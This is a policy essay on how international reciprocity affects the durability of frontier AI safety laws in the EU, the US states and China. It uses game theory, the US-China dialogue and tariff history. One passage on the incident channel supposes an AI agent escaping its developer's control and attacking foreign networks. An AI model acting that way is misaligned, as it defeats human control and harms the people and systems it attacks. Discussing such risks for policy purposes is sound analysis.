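# How international reciprocity shapes the durability of frontier AI safety rules

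## Frontier AI rules, exporters and what it means for a rule to last

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and lawmakers often define it by the computing power used to train a model. Between 2023 and 2026 the European Union, China and three American states adopted rules on how developers test, secure and release such models and report accidents involving them. A safety regime is a set of such rules and the bodies that enforce them. Each regime covers one market or territory, but the companies it regulates sell in many markets.

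From January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Suppose an American company pays for that audit and competes for customers in Brazil against a developer that does no business in Illinois and whose own country requires no audit. To remove this cost disadvantage, the American company can press Illinois to drop the audit, or press the federal government to get the rival's government to require one, perhaps in exchange for easier access to the American market. Such a deal would rest on reciprocity, meaning that each country's obligation or concession depends on what the others do.

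No one yet knows whether reciprocal deals make safety rules firmer or weaker over time when exporters bear the cost, because no binding reciprocal regime for frontier AI has run long enough for anyone to observe the outcome. Any answer has to come from theory, other industries and the early record of AI lobbying.

### The rules enacted by the end of 2026

The EU AI Act covers the most models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, describes the Act's two tiers of duties. Developers of any general-purpose model trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds four duties: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The Act states these broadly, and a voluntary Code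 of Practice supplies the detail. The duties apply to any developer that markets its model in the Union, wherever it has its offices.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The classification rule, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces, depends on capability, impact and training compute, and not on the law of the developer's home country.

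California, New York and Illinois have enacted nearly the same law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays its heaviest duties by a year.

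All three laws bind anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define that risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. A "large frontier developer", one with over $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

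| Law | Where the heavier duties begin | Time to report a serious incident | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the voluntary code | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional; the developer discloses any it used |
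| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional; the developer discloses any it used |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These state laws also cover developers based elsewhere. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it covers a French or Chinese developer with customers in Manhattan just as it covers a Californian one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will deploy their models in those states as well as the rest of the country.

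Each state also accepts compliance with certain federal rules in place of its own. In California and New York, a developer may meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois extends this option to its whole Act if the federal rule includes comparable audits. Following an identical EU or South Korean law would not count as compliance in any of the three states.

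State legislation can give foreign rules a limited role. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires California's Department of Technology to consider international standards in its annual recommendations for changing the law's definitions. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly would go further. It would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant with part of the bill if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU Act. This concession would be one-way, since Europe would have no obligation to Illinois in return.

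China has built its rules around services and applications. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists Chinese measures on generative AI services, labeling of generated content, human-like interaction and AI agents. The 2025 labeling measures require both visible marks and marks embedded in the file. The 2023 generative AI measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could sway public opinion. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever other countries require, so they don't cover a Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers.

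The Western laws resemble one another without any legal tie between them. CSIS doubts that Europe exported its model to the American states, and points instead to the many companies, academics and civil society groups that worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then chaired a working group on the EU code. This is a plausible explanation for why the laws are similar, but it gives much less reason to expect them to stay similar. If California loosened its law next year, nothing in the EU's classification rule or New York's law would entitle anyone to respond.

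### Exporters and what compliance costs them

An exporter here is a company that earns revenue abroad from AI models, cloud access to them, or the chips that run them. Safety rules burden some of these businesses much more than others.

Frontier AI safety rules place nearly all their direct duties on model developers. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check on their customers, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties on cloud providers or chip makers. Safety rules affect those companies indirectly, through what developers buy from them, and a cloud provider that hosts many developers' models may care little which developer wins a foreign customer. Some companies have more than one of these roles. Google, for example, develops models, rents out computing power and designs chips, so a single rule can create conflicting interests within the company.

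Publishers of open weights release a model's numerical parameters for anyone to download, and may earn money from hosting, support or related products. The three state laws count the release as deployment, which they define to include making a model available for copying or modification. Once the files are out, the publisher cannot meter their use or recall them, so any safety work has to come before release. A publisher whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, stays under $500 million does not face the heavier state duties, however capable its model is.

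Compliance cost is what a rule costs a company in money, delay, lost sales and disclosure. For an exporter it matters a good deal whether the cost grows with sales:

- **One-off costs.** A developer writes its first safety framework, sets up channels for incident reports and whistleblowers, and strengthens the security of its model weights.
- **Recurring costs that do not depend on sales.** These include the yearly review of the framework, the Illinois audit and the transparency report for each new model. The bill is much the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million.
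- **Costs that grow with sales.** Monitoring use and investigating incidents take more staff as the customer base grows. A month's delay before release also costs more in a large market than in a small one.

A compliance cost that rises with sales puts an exporter at a disadvantage in every contract it bids for, while a fixed cost weighs most on smaller companies and adds little to the price of the next foreign sale. Most of the duties in the three state laws impose fixed costs, which weakens the argument that regulated exporters are undercut abroad on price. Delay and lost sales better explain how rules could hurt exporters. The extreme case is an outright ban on foreign customers, such as the federal export directive of June 12, 2026, which CSIS reports blocked non-U.S. citizens from Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic.

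Disclosure has a less obvious drawback. Developers can redact trade secrets, but all three laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises more can be fined for more. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and a law that relies on such frameworks may weaken even if no one lobbies against it.

The statutes specify only some of the costs to developers. New York and Illinois each charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of running the scheme, but neither names a sum. Both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois adds $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The European Commission puts the cost of training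 a model at its 10²⁵ threshold in the tens of millions, so the fines are small by comparison. The audit that Illinois requires may be the larger expense. The developer and the auditor negotiate the price, and nobody has yet paid for an audit under the law because the duty begins only in 2028.

### Four ways a rule loses force

Durability is how well a rule keeps its force over time, in its text, enforcement and fit to the technology. A rule can lose force through repeal, dilution, non-enforcement or drift.

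**Repeal** removes the rule. In a federal country, the national legislature can do the same to a state law through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the clause would probably affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. Yet the same draft would write most of those laws' duties into federal law and require audits every six months, twice as often as Illinois does. If Congress passed it unchanged, it would displace three state rules, but the burden on developers might well rise, which a count of repeals alone would miss. The draft's prospects are uncertain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier proposal to pause state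 AI laws for ten years with no such duties to replace them.

**Dilution** leaves a rule in place but makes it less demanding or postpones its start date. The requirement cut has usually been outside audits. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive drafts, includes a version that required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers deleted that requirement before passage. In New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law omits audits and whistleblower protections and carries lower fines than the original proposal. The legislature repealed the version that the governor had signed in December 2025 and replaced it before it could take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the replacement as aligning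 New York's law with California's.

This is weak evidence about durability, because a duty that never applied could not lose force. It does show which duties meet the most resistance. Illinois then adopted the audit that the other two had dropped, so not every change has removed a duty.

**Non-enforcement** means that a rule stays in law but the authorities do not apply it. This could happen in New York and Illinois, where only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties and neither state's law gives private citizens a right to sue. How far each law is enforced in a given year could therefore depend on one elected official's priorities. Reciprocity makes this harder, because a country that keeps its rule on condition that others keep theirs has to know whether the others enforce them. Many countries have little capacity to enforce such rules. The World Internet Conference assessed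 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. It found a similar gap in controls on deployment.

**Drift** occurs when a rule loses force because the technology changes and the rule's text does not. For example, a law might apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a time when training a model with some dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶. If better methods halved that requirement every year (an illustrative rate), then after one year a developer could train an equally dangerous model with exactly 10²⁶ operations, and the law would not apply to it.

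Lawmakers acknowledged this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model reported to have cost only $6 million, prompted attempts to extend rules to cheaper systems. CSIS notes that the computing behind the model seems to have cost much more. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, but the final text does not.

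A second gap in the definitions is that the state laws count the computing used for original training and for later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but not the computing a model uses while it answers a question. The World Internet Conference names that use of computing as one reason frontier models have recently become better at complex problems. A developer could make a model more capable this way without moving any closer to the threshold.

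How fast a rule drifts depends partly on who may amend it. The European Commission must update its thresholds when technology makes that necessary, and it can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The two rules also start from different thresholds. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Those counts rest on outside estimates and may well be low. For a company that dislikes a rule, drift is the easiest of the four outcomes to achieve, because the company only has to prevent an update and needs no repeal vote or friendly prosecutor.

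### The two arguments

There are two rival arguments about how reciprocity will affect rules of this kind. Both start from the same cost, but they differ on how exporters will respond to it.

The strengthening argument holds that exporters bound at home work to bind their foreign rivals:

1. A safety rule at home imposes costs on exporters that some of their foreign rivals do not bear.
2. Exporters that cannot get rid of the rule at home do better if their rivals face an equivalent one.
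3. They therefore lobby their own government to seek equivalent rules abroad, and a reciprocal deal gives that government something to offer.
4. Foreign governments accept because their own exporters want what the deal offers, such as access to the market.
5. Each newly bound group of exporters then has the same reason to bind the rest and to complain about lax enforcement, so the rules spread and tighten.

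The erosion argument holds that producers everywhere gain from looser rules:

1. Compliance costs reduce the profits of producers in every country that has a safety rule.
2. If all the countries loosen their rules together, every producer saves money and none loses ground to a foreign rival.
3. Producers of different countries therefore press their governments in the same direction, while the people who would bear the added risk are many and poorly organized.
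4. A reciprocal deal gives governments a place to agree on looser rules, and each can defend its own concession by pointing to the others'.
5. The rules therefore loosen together, whether by open amendment, by weak enforcement or by a shared failure to update them.

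## Kinds of reciprocity and when they hold

Both arguments assume that a reciprocal deal gives each government leverage over the others, but many deals that diplomats call reciprocal do not. Two countries can have matching laws that neither would change in response to the other, or they can promise only to hold talks. Reciprocity can support or undermine a safety rule only if one side would respond to the other's breach by withdrawing something the other wants.

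### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

States have no government above them to enforce their agreements, so they rely partly on reciprocity. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, divided it into two kinds. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equal value, usually at once or on a fixed schedule. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equal value more loosely, may treat their partners as a group, and rely on norms of obligation. Their exchanges only have to balance roughly over time.

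A specific deal on frontier AI might commit the United States to require yearly audits of its developers for as long as China required equivalent ones. Under a diffuse arrangement, each member of a group would keep a serious safety regime, and nobody would weigh one member's audits against another's incident reports. *How to understand international society differently* quotes Keohane's description of members who contribute their share for the good of the whole group, without expecting a reward from any particular member.

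Specific reciprocity makes a breach easier to identify, so the injured side knows when to respond. But it requires the parties to agree on what counts as equivalent. It isn't obvious how many security inspections equal one pre-release test, and each government has reason to overvalue its own concession. Timing is also a problem. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that a party that has to act first risks exploitation and so needs some trust.

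Even before any deal exists, the prospect of reciprocity could also postpone AI safety rules that a country would otherwise have adopted by itself. Keohane cites a 1984 lecture in which Arthur Dunkel, then head of the postwar trade agreement GATT, said that a country might delay cutting its tariffs because the delay may induce other countries to cut theirs sooner. A government that hopes to trade its AI safety rule for a foreign one has the same reason to wait.

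Diffuse reciprocity avoids much of this bargaining and can survive a single lapse by one member. But it makes doing less than one's share easier, because nobody has specified the share. Keohane concluded that neither kind is a perfect formula for cooperation and that some trade institutions capture part of the benefit of each. Governments that trust each other as little as the United States and China do would probably have to start with specific exchanges.

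### Similar laws, large markets and unrelated retaliation

Harmonization means that countries adopt the same or similar rules. It can exist without reciprocity, as it does among the three American states, whose laws do not depend on one another. Countries can also reciprocate while having quite different rules. For example, one country might admit foreign models to its market in return for another country's promise to test them.

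A large market can spread its rules without other governments' agreement, as the EU does with developers based elsewhere. Those developers' home governments have made no commitment to the EU that they could break.

Retaliation over an unrelated matter is harder to distinguish from reciprocity because it also depends on what the other side does. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to effectively eliminate export controls on rare earth elements and to end retaliation against American semiconductor manufacturers. A similar dispute followed on November 16, 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony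 to the United States would expire later that month.

In both years China was responding to American trade measures. A Chinese or American developer could have skipped every safety test without provoking either government to act. The two governments could change this by agreeing, for example, that a country that stops testing its models loses access to the other's chips. Without such a link between chip controls and safety rules, the controls make AI talks harder and do nothing to keep a testing rule in force.

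### When the threat to withdraw sustains a rule

Game theorists study this kind of threat with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries have agreed to enforce the same costly safety rule on their developers. In each period, each country either complies or secretly lets its developers off. There are four possible payoffs for a country:

- **T**, if it cheats while the other complies
- **R**, if both comply
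- **P**, if both defect
- **S**, if it complies while the other cheats

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. In a single round, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, even though both would prefer R.

Repetition can change this, because a country that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, d, which is the fraction, between 0 and 1, that a payoff one period away is worth today. It reflects both patience and the chance that the relationship survives. If a government values next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's, and sees a 10 percent chance each year that the deal will collapse for reasons other than cheating, its d is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86.

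Now suppose that each country complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then withdraws for good. A country that always complies receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A country that cheats receives T for one period and P ever after, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

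d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a country gains by cheating for one period. The bottom is how far its payoff falls when the other side withdraws. If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the minimum d is 2/4, or 0.5.

This assumes that the other country responds in the very next period. If cheating goes unseen for L periods, the cheater collects T in each of them before its payoff falls to P, and the condition becomes

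dᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The term dᴸ is today's value of a payoff that arrives when the punishment begins. With the same payoffs and L = 4, d⁴ must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.84. If each period is three months, a one-year delay in detection raises the minimum d from 0.5 to about 0.84 per quarter.

These minimums assume the harshest punishment, a permanent withdrawal. Parties to real agreements often suspend a benefit for a while and then restore it, which deters less. With the payoffs above and immediate detection, a one-period suspension lowers the cheater's payoff by 2 in the next period, against a gain of 2 now, so it doesn't deter cheating at any d below 1. A two-period suspension deters cheating only if d is at least 0.62. Restoring the benefit is useful when a government may have misread the evidence, but the parties then have to value the future more for the deal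 to hold.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee compliance, since two countries that both expect cheating can cheat from the start. A known end date is worse, because in the last round neither country has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Each can foresee this in the round before, so both cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Keohane notes that this result depends heavily on perfect information, and that a little uncertainty about the other player can make reciprocity rational again.

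### Verification, speed and a lasting lead

Verification mainly reduces L. For some duties L is already short, because anyone can see whether a developer has published its safety framework. But a foreign government may not learn for many months that a developer weakened the security of its model weights or skipped a test before using a model internally, and the developer's own regulator may not know either. Few of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, so long delays would probably be common.

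Inspections can be useful even if they don't catch every breach immediately. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching a cheat in each period, detection takes four periods on average, and the minimum d in the example is 0.8.

Inspectors can also make mistakes, and a false accusation may set off an undeserved punishment. In a study of climate treaties, the economist Bård Harstad found that when monitoring is imperfect, countries can invest in technologies that substitute for polluting, which reduces both the need for long, costly punishments and the chance of triggering one. The nearest equivalent in AI would be cheaper and faster safety testing. A developer that can finish its tests in a day gains little by skipping them, so T moves closer to R.

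Rapid AI progress makes the condition harder to meet. A developer that skips a three-month delay gains more when three months separate an ordinary model from a much better one, which raises T. Rapid progress also makes a fixed delay in detection more harmful, because six months of hidden cheating might once have covered a single generation of models and may now cover several. Governments may also discount the future of a deal more heavily if they expect the technology to make its terms obsolete. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that older safety regimes in fields such as nuclear power and public health learned by doing, and that shorter response times may make this infeasible for AI.

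A lasting lead weakens the rule most. In the basic model, the cheater's payoff falls to P once the other side withdraws. But a country that used its undetected months to train a better model still has that model after its rival finds out. If the lead is worth 1 in every later period, the cheater receives 2 after detection, and the minimum d rises from 0.5 to 0.67 even if the response is immediate. If the cheater receives 3, it does as well after detection as it would have by complying, and no value of d below 1 sustains the rule.

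| Periods before the response | Base case (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) | Faster progress (T = 9) | Lasting lead (cheater receives 2 after detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The payoffs in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for any government. They still show why an AI deal may need better verification than a tariff deal. A country can largely undo its partner's gain by reimposing a tariff, but it cannot take away a rival's knowledge of how to build a model.

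Governments may also disagree about the payoffs. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players together had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know exactly where the danger point lay, or how bad the consequences would be, contributions collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate. This problem is acute for frontier AI because experts disagree about which capabilities would be catastrophic and when they might arrive.

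### Punishments that also hurt the punisher

So far we have assumed that the injured country always carries out its threat, but Barrett (1998) argued in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that it often would not. Diplomats can renegotiate after a breach, and they may agree to overlook it if punishing the cheater would hurt the remaining members. A potential cheater can predict this, so Barrett counted a threat as credible only if the countries that have to carry it out would prefer, as a group, to do so.

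His model shows why the number of members matters. Suppose that each country that complies loses 5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. If all three members of an agreement comply, each gains 6 and loses 5, for a net gain of 1. If one cheats, the other two would each have a net loss of 1 if they kept complying and would get 0 if they withdrew, so their threat to withdraw is credible.

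With four members, each gains 3 if all comply. If one cheats, the other three still gain 1 each if they keep complying, but would get 0 if they withdrew. They therefore tolerate the cheat, who receives 6 instead of 3. Adding the fourth member makes the agreement more valuable, but members can no longer enforce it by threatening to withdraw.

Throughout Barrett's model, the largest group of countries that can sustain full cooperation shrinks as the total gains from cooperation grow. Depending on the problem, that limit can be fewer than three countries or at least 200. Nearly worldwide cooperation holds only when it achieves little. The model is deliberately simple and treats all countries as identical, which they are not in AI. Barrett also says little about agreements that achieve only part of what is possible.

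Frontier AI has an advantage here because few countries have developers at the frontier, and the United States and China could accomplish a good deal between them. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, if one side breaks the agreement, the other always does better by withdrawing than by complying alone.

But some safety rules don't create a prisoner's dilemma, because they protect the country that has them. Suppose American audits catch models that would help criminals attack American hospitals. If China stopped auditing its own developers, the United States could threaten to end its audits too, but doing so would expose American hospitals to more attacks, so China would have little reason to believe the threat. The United States would also have little need to make it, because the audits are worth keeping whatever China does.

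The threat to withdraw therefore matters most for duties that a government would impose only if its rivals did too, such as a long delay before release or a pause in training. A cheater would also gain the largest lead by breaking these duties, so they are the hardest for reciprocity to sustain.

Countries can get around part of this problem by withholding something other than the safety rule. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that trade sanctions against countries outside a treaty can make each country want to join if enough others do. A government could keep its own safety rule and punish the other side by refusing market access to untested foreign models. Its own customers would lose access to those models, but this would probably do the country less harm than giving up the rule.

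Scholars dispute how much reciprocity matters in practice, since states mostly comply with the treaties they sign. Barrett describes the two positions. Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states comply because of a norm of compliance, noting that treaties rarely authorize sanctions and states rarely use them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid commitments deep enough to need enforcement.

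Barrett argues that getting states to join is harder than stopping members from cheating. The worst a member can do is behave as though it had left, so a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving is also strong enough to stop them from cheating. The point made by Downs and his colleagues is a warning for AI, because two governments' attendance at every meeting they promised to attend is weak evidence that they would also keep an expensive rule on training or release.

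### Promises between developers

The analysis so far treats each country as a single player with fixed payoffs. Gowa (1986), in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, criticized Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who popularized the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a guide to cooperation, for doing the same. She argued that focusing on the international system understates the influence of what happens inside states. In frontier AI, companies inside those states have also begun to make their restraint conditional on one another's.

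Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company says it will have in place as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

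Mengesha describes a provision that already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He thinks open, conditional commitments are the right kind of mechanism, but notes that this one relaxes a commitment and does not improve the response to a failure.

The new condition depends on a rival's position in the race, not its safety practices. Anthropic would no longer have to pause if a careful competitor were close behind it, but would still have to if the only competitor were reckless and far behind. The policy is conditional but not reciprocal, because no competitor has promised anything in return. The change fits what the repeated-game model predicts for a company that expected to comply alone, but Anthropic may have had other reasons, and a single case cannot confirm the model.

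Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to a mutual arrangement. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

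Either company could withhold access from its evaluators if the other did. Nothing in ANI's account suggests that either made its promise conditional on the other's, so these are matching pledges with, at most, an informal expectation between them. Coordination on pace would go further, because a developer that slowed its training could speed up again as soon as a rival did, which is the kind of threat the model describes. However, Amodei proposed coordinated pacing only as a non-binding goal.

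Companies also differ from states, as Barrett points out, because they can sign a contract and rely on the courts to enforce it when the law allows them to cooperate. Their agreement then need not enforce itself. But if the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly. Depending on how competition law treats it, a pacing agreement between American developers might therefore be easier to enforce than one between countries, or it might be unlawful.

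Mengesha proposes a public registry that could make conditional promises clearer. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating which events would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Some could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act. If the registry gave rivals access to a company's plan, they could see in advance how it would respond to a breach. Nobody has yet built such a registry, so there is no evidence on whether companies would file honest plans.

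### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials often use the word "reciprocity", but not for anything as specific as an AI rule. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit in Beijing says the countries' relationship as a whole should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". In November, Chinese President Xi Jinping applied the word to work on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

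The same summits did produce a specific exchange on trade. The two governments set up a Board of Trade to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Each side can see what it gives and gets, and can restore its tariffs if the other does. But the board deals in "non-sensitive" goods, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that phrase as excluding AI and advanced chips.

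The US and Chinese governments agreed to communicate about AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported the plan for formal talks in May. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

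Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could become a small specific exchange, because either government could withhold its testing methods if the other offered nothing useful, and the other would then lose that information. Neither government has promised to require the tests they plan to discuss.

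The incident channel needs even less reciprocity. If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, both governments would want Beijing to know that the attack was an accident. Each side gains from using the channel as long as the other answers, so the situation is closer to a coordination problem than to a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side has to threaten the other to keep the channel open.

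The channel could still help a later deal by letting each government learn sooner of accidents in the other's territory. It would do less to expose deliberate cheating, because governments have no reason to report their own. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* suggests that China has a real interest in rules on misuse and crisis communication, because American cyber tools that it cannot obtain might threaten its infrastructure. The same analysis predicts that China will keep accelerating its work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead.

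The Shenzhen meeting on November 19, held alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, came closer to a substantive obligation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's account of an agreement that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Either side could withdraw if it believed the other had automated its forces. But the American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent's account also includes no means of verification. L in the model could be very long, because a foreign observer would find it very hard to tell whether a human had made a given decision.

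The agreement also concerns how armed forces use AI, and leaves developers free to train and release models as before. On rules for developers, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". According to Global Times' account of the meeting, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. This is a shared aim with no stated duty for developers in either country.

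As of late November, Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expected that meeting to settle the tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce. The truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An AI agreement there would have the kind of reciprocity that matters for durability if it named a rule that both countries had to enforce and something each could withhold if the other did not enforce it.

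## How reciprocal deals bring exporters into politics

The strengthening argument is based on a theory about tariffs. Rich democracies cut their tariffs to low levels in the decades after the Second World War, although standard models of politics predict that democracies will keep tariffs high. One explanation is that governments had begun exchanging their own tariff cuts for foreign ones, which gave exporters a reason to fight tariffs at home.

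### Why exporters stayed out of tariff fights before 1934

A tariff on shoes lets domestic shoemakers charge more. There are few of them and each gains a lot, so they organize. Shoe buyers pay for the tariff, but each pays too little to make a campaign worthwhile. According to Gilligan's *Empowering Exporters* (1997), most American groups that asked Congress for protection before the New Deal got it.

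Exporters had some reason to object to tariffs, which raised the price of their imported materials and could provoke other countries into closing their markets. But a wheat exporter that campaigned against a shoe tariff would have helped every other exporter as much as itself, so each had reason to leave the campaigning to others.

The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 changed this. It let the president, at first for three years, raise or lower American duties by up to 50 percent in agreements with other countries. The United States could now cut its duties in exchange for a foreign cut on a particular product, such as American cars, and the carmakers knew they would get most of the benefit. By 1939 the government had concluded 22 agreements.

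Tariff cuts before the 1934 Act had not lasted. Hiscox (1999), in *The Magic Bullet?*, recounts that the Democrats, then the party of freer trade, lowered tariffs unilaterally in 1894 and 1913. Each time, the Republicans raised them again when they returned to power. The Republicans opposed the 1934 Act almost unanimously, and their platforms of 1936 and 1940 promised to repeal it. But when they regained control of Congress after the war, they renewed it with new restrictions, and in 1953 House Republicans voted 180 to 25 for another extension.

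### How much of the change came from reciprocity

Gilligan attributes the change to reciprocity. He tested this on trade legislation from 1890 onward and found that demand for liberalization rose when the legislation was reciprocal. Hiscox disputes much of the theory but accepts the evidence, from Gilligan's study of twelve trade bills from before and after 1934, that export interests came to have more effect on how members of Congress voted. Hiscox adds that import-competing industries, which sell at home against foreign goods, also gained influence over votes. Reciprocity brought exporters into trade politics, but their opponents remained active, so its net effect is harder to establish.

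Another possible cause is the war, which wrecked the factories of America's main competitors. For some years, even American textile and shoe companies exported more and faced few imports. Hiscox thinks Republicans stopped trying to repeal the Act because of this and longer-term changes in the two parties' supporters. Irwin and Kroszner (1999), in *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in Securing Policy Change*, found little evidence that Republicans had changed their ideology and more evidence that they had become sensitive to export interests. They concluded that the Republican shift required both the new export opportunities and the stronger lobbying position that the Act gave exporters. This seems the safest interpretation, although one country's history isn't enough to separate the effects of two causes that arrived within about a decade of each other.

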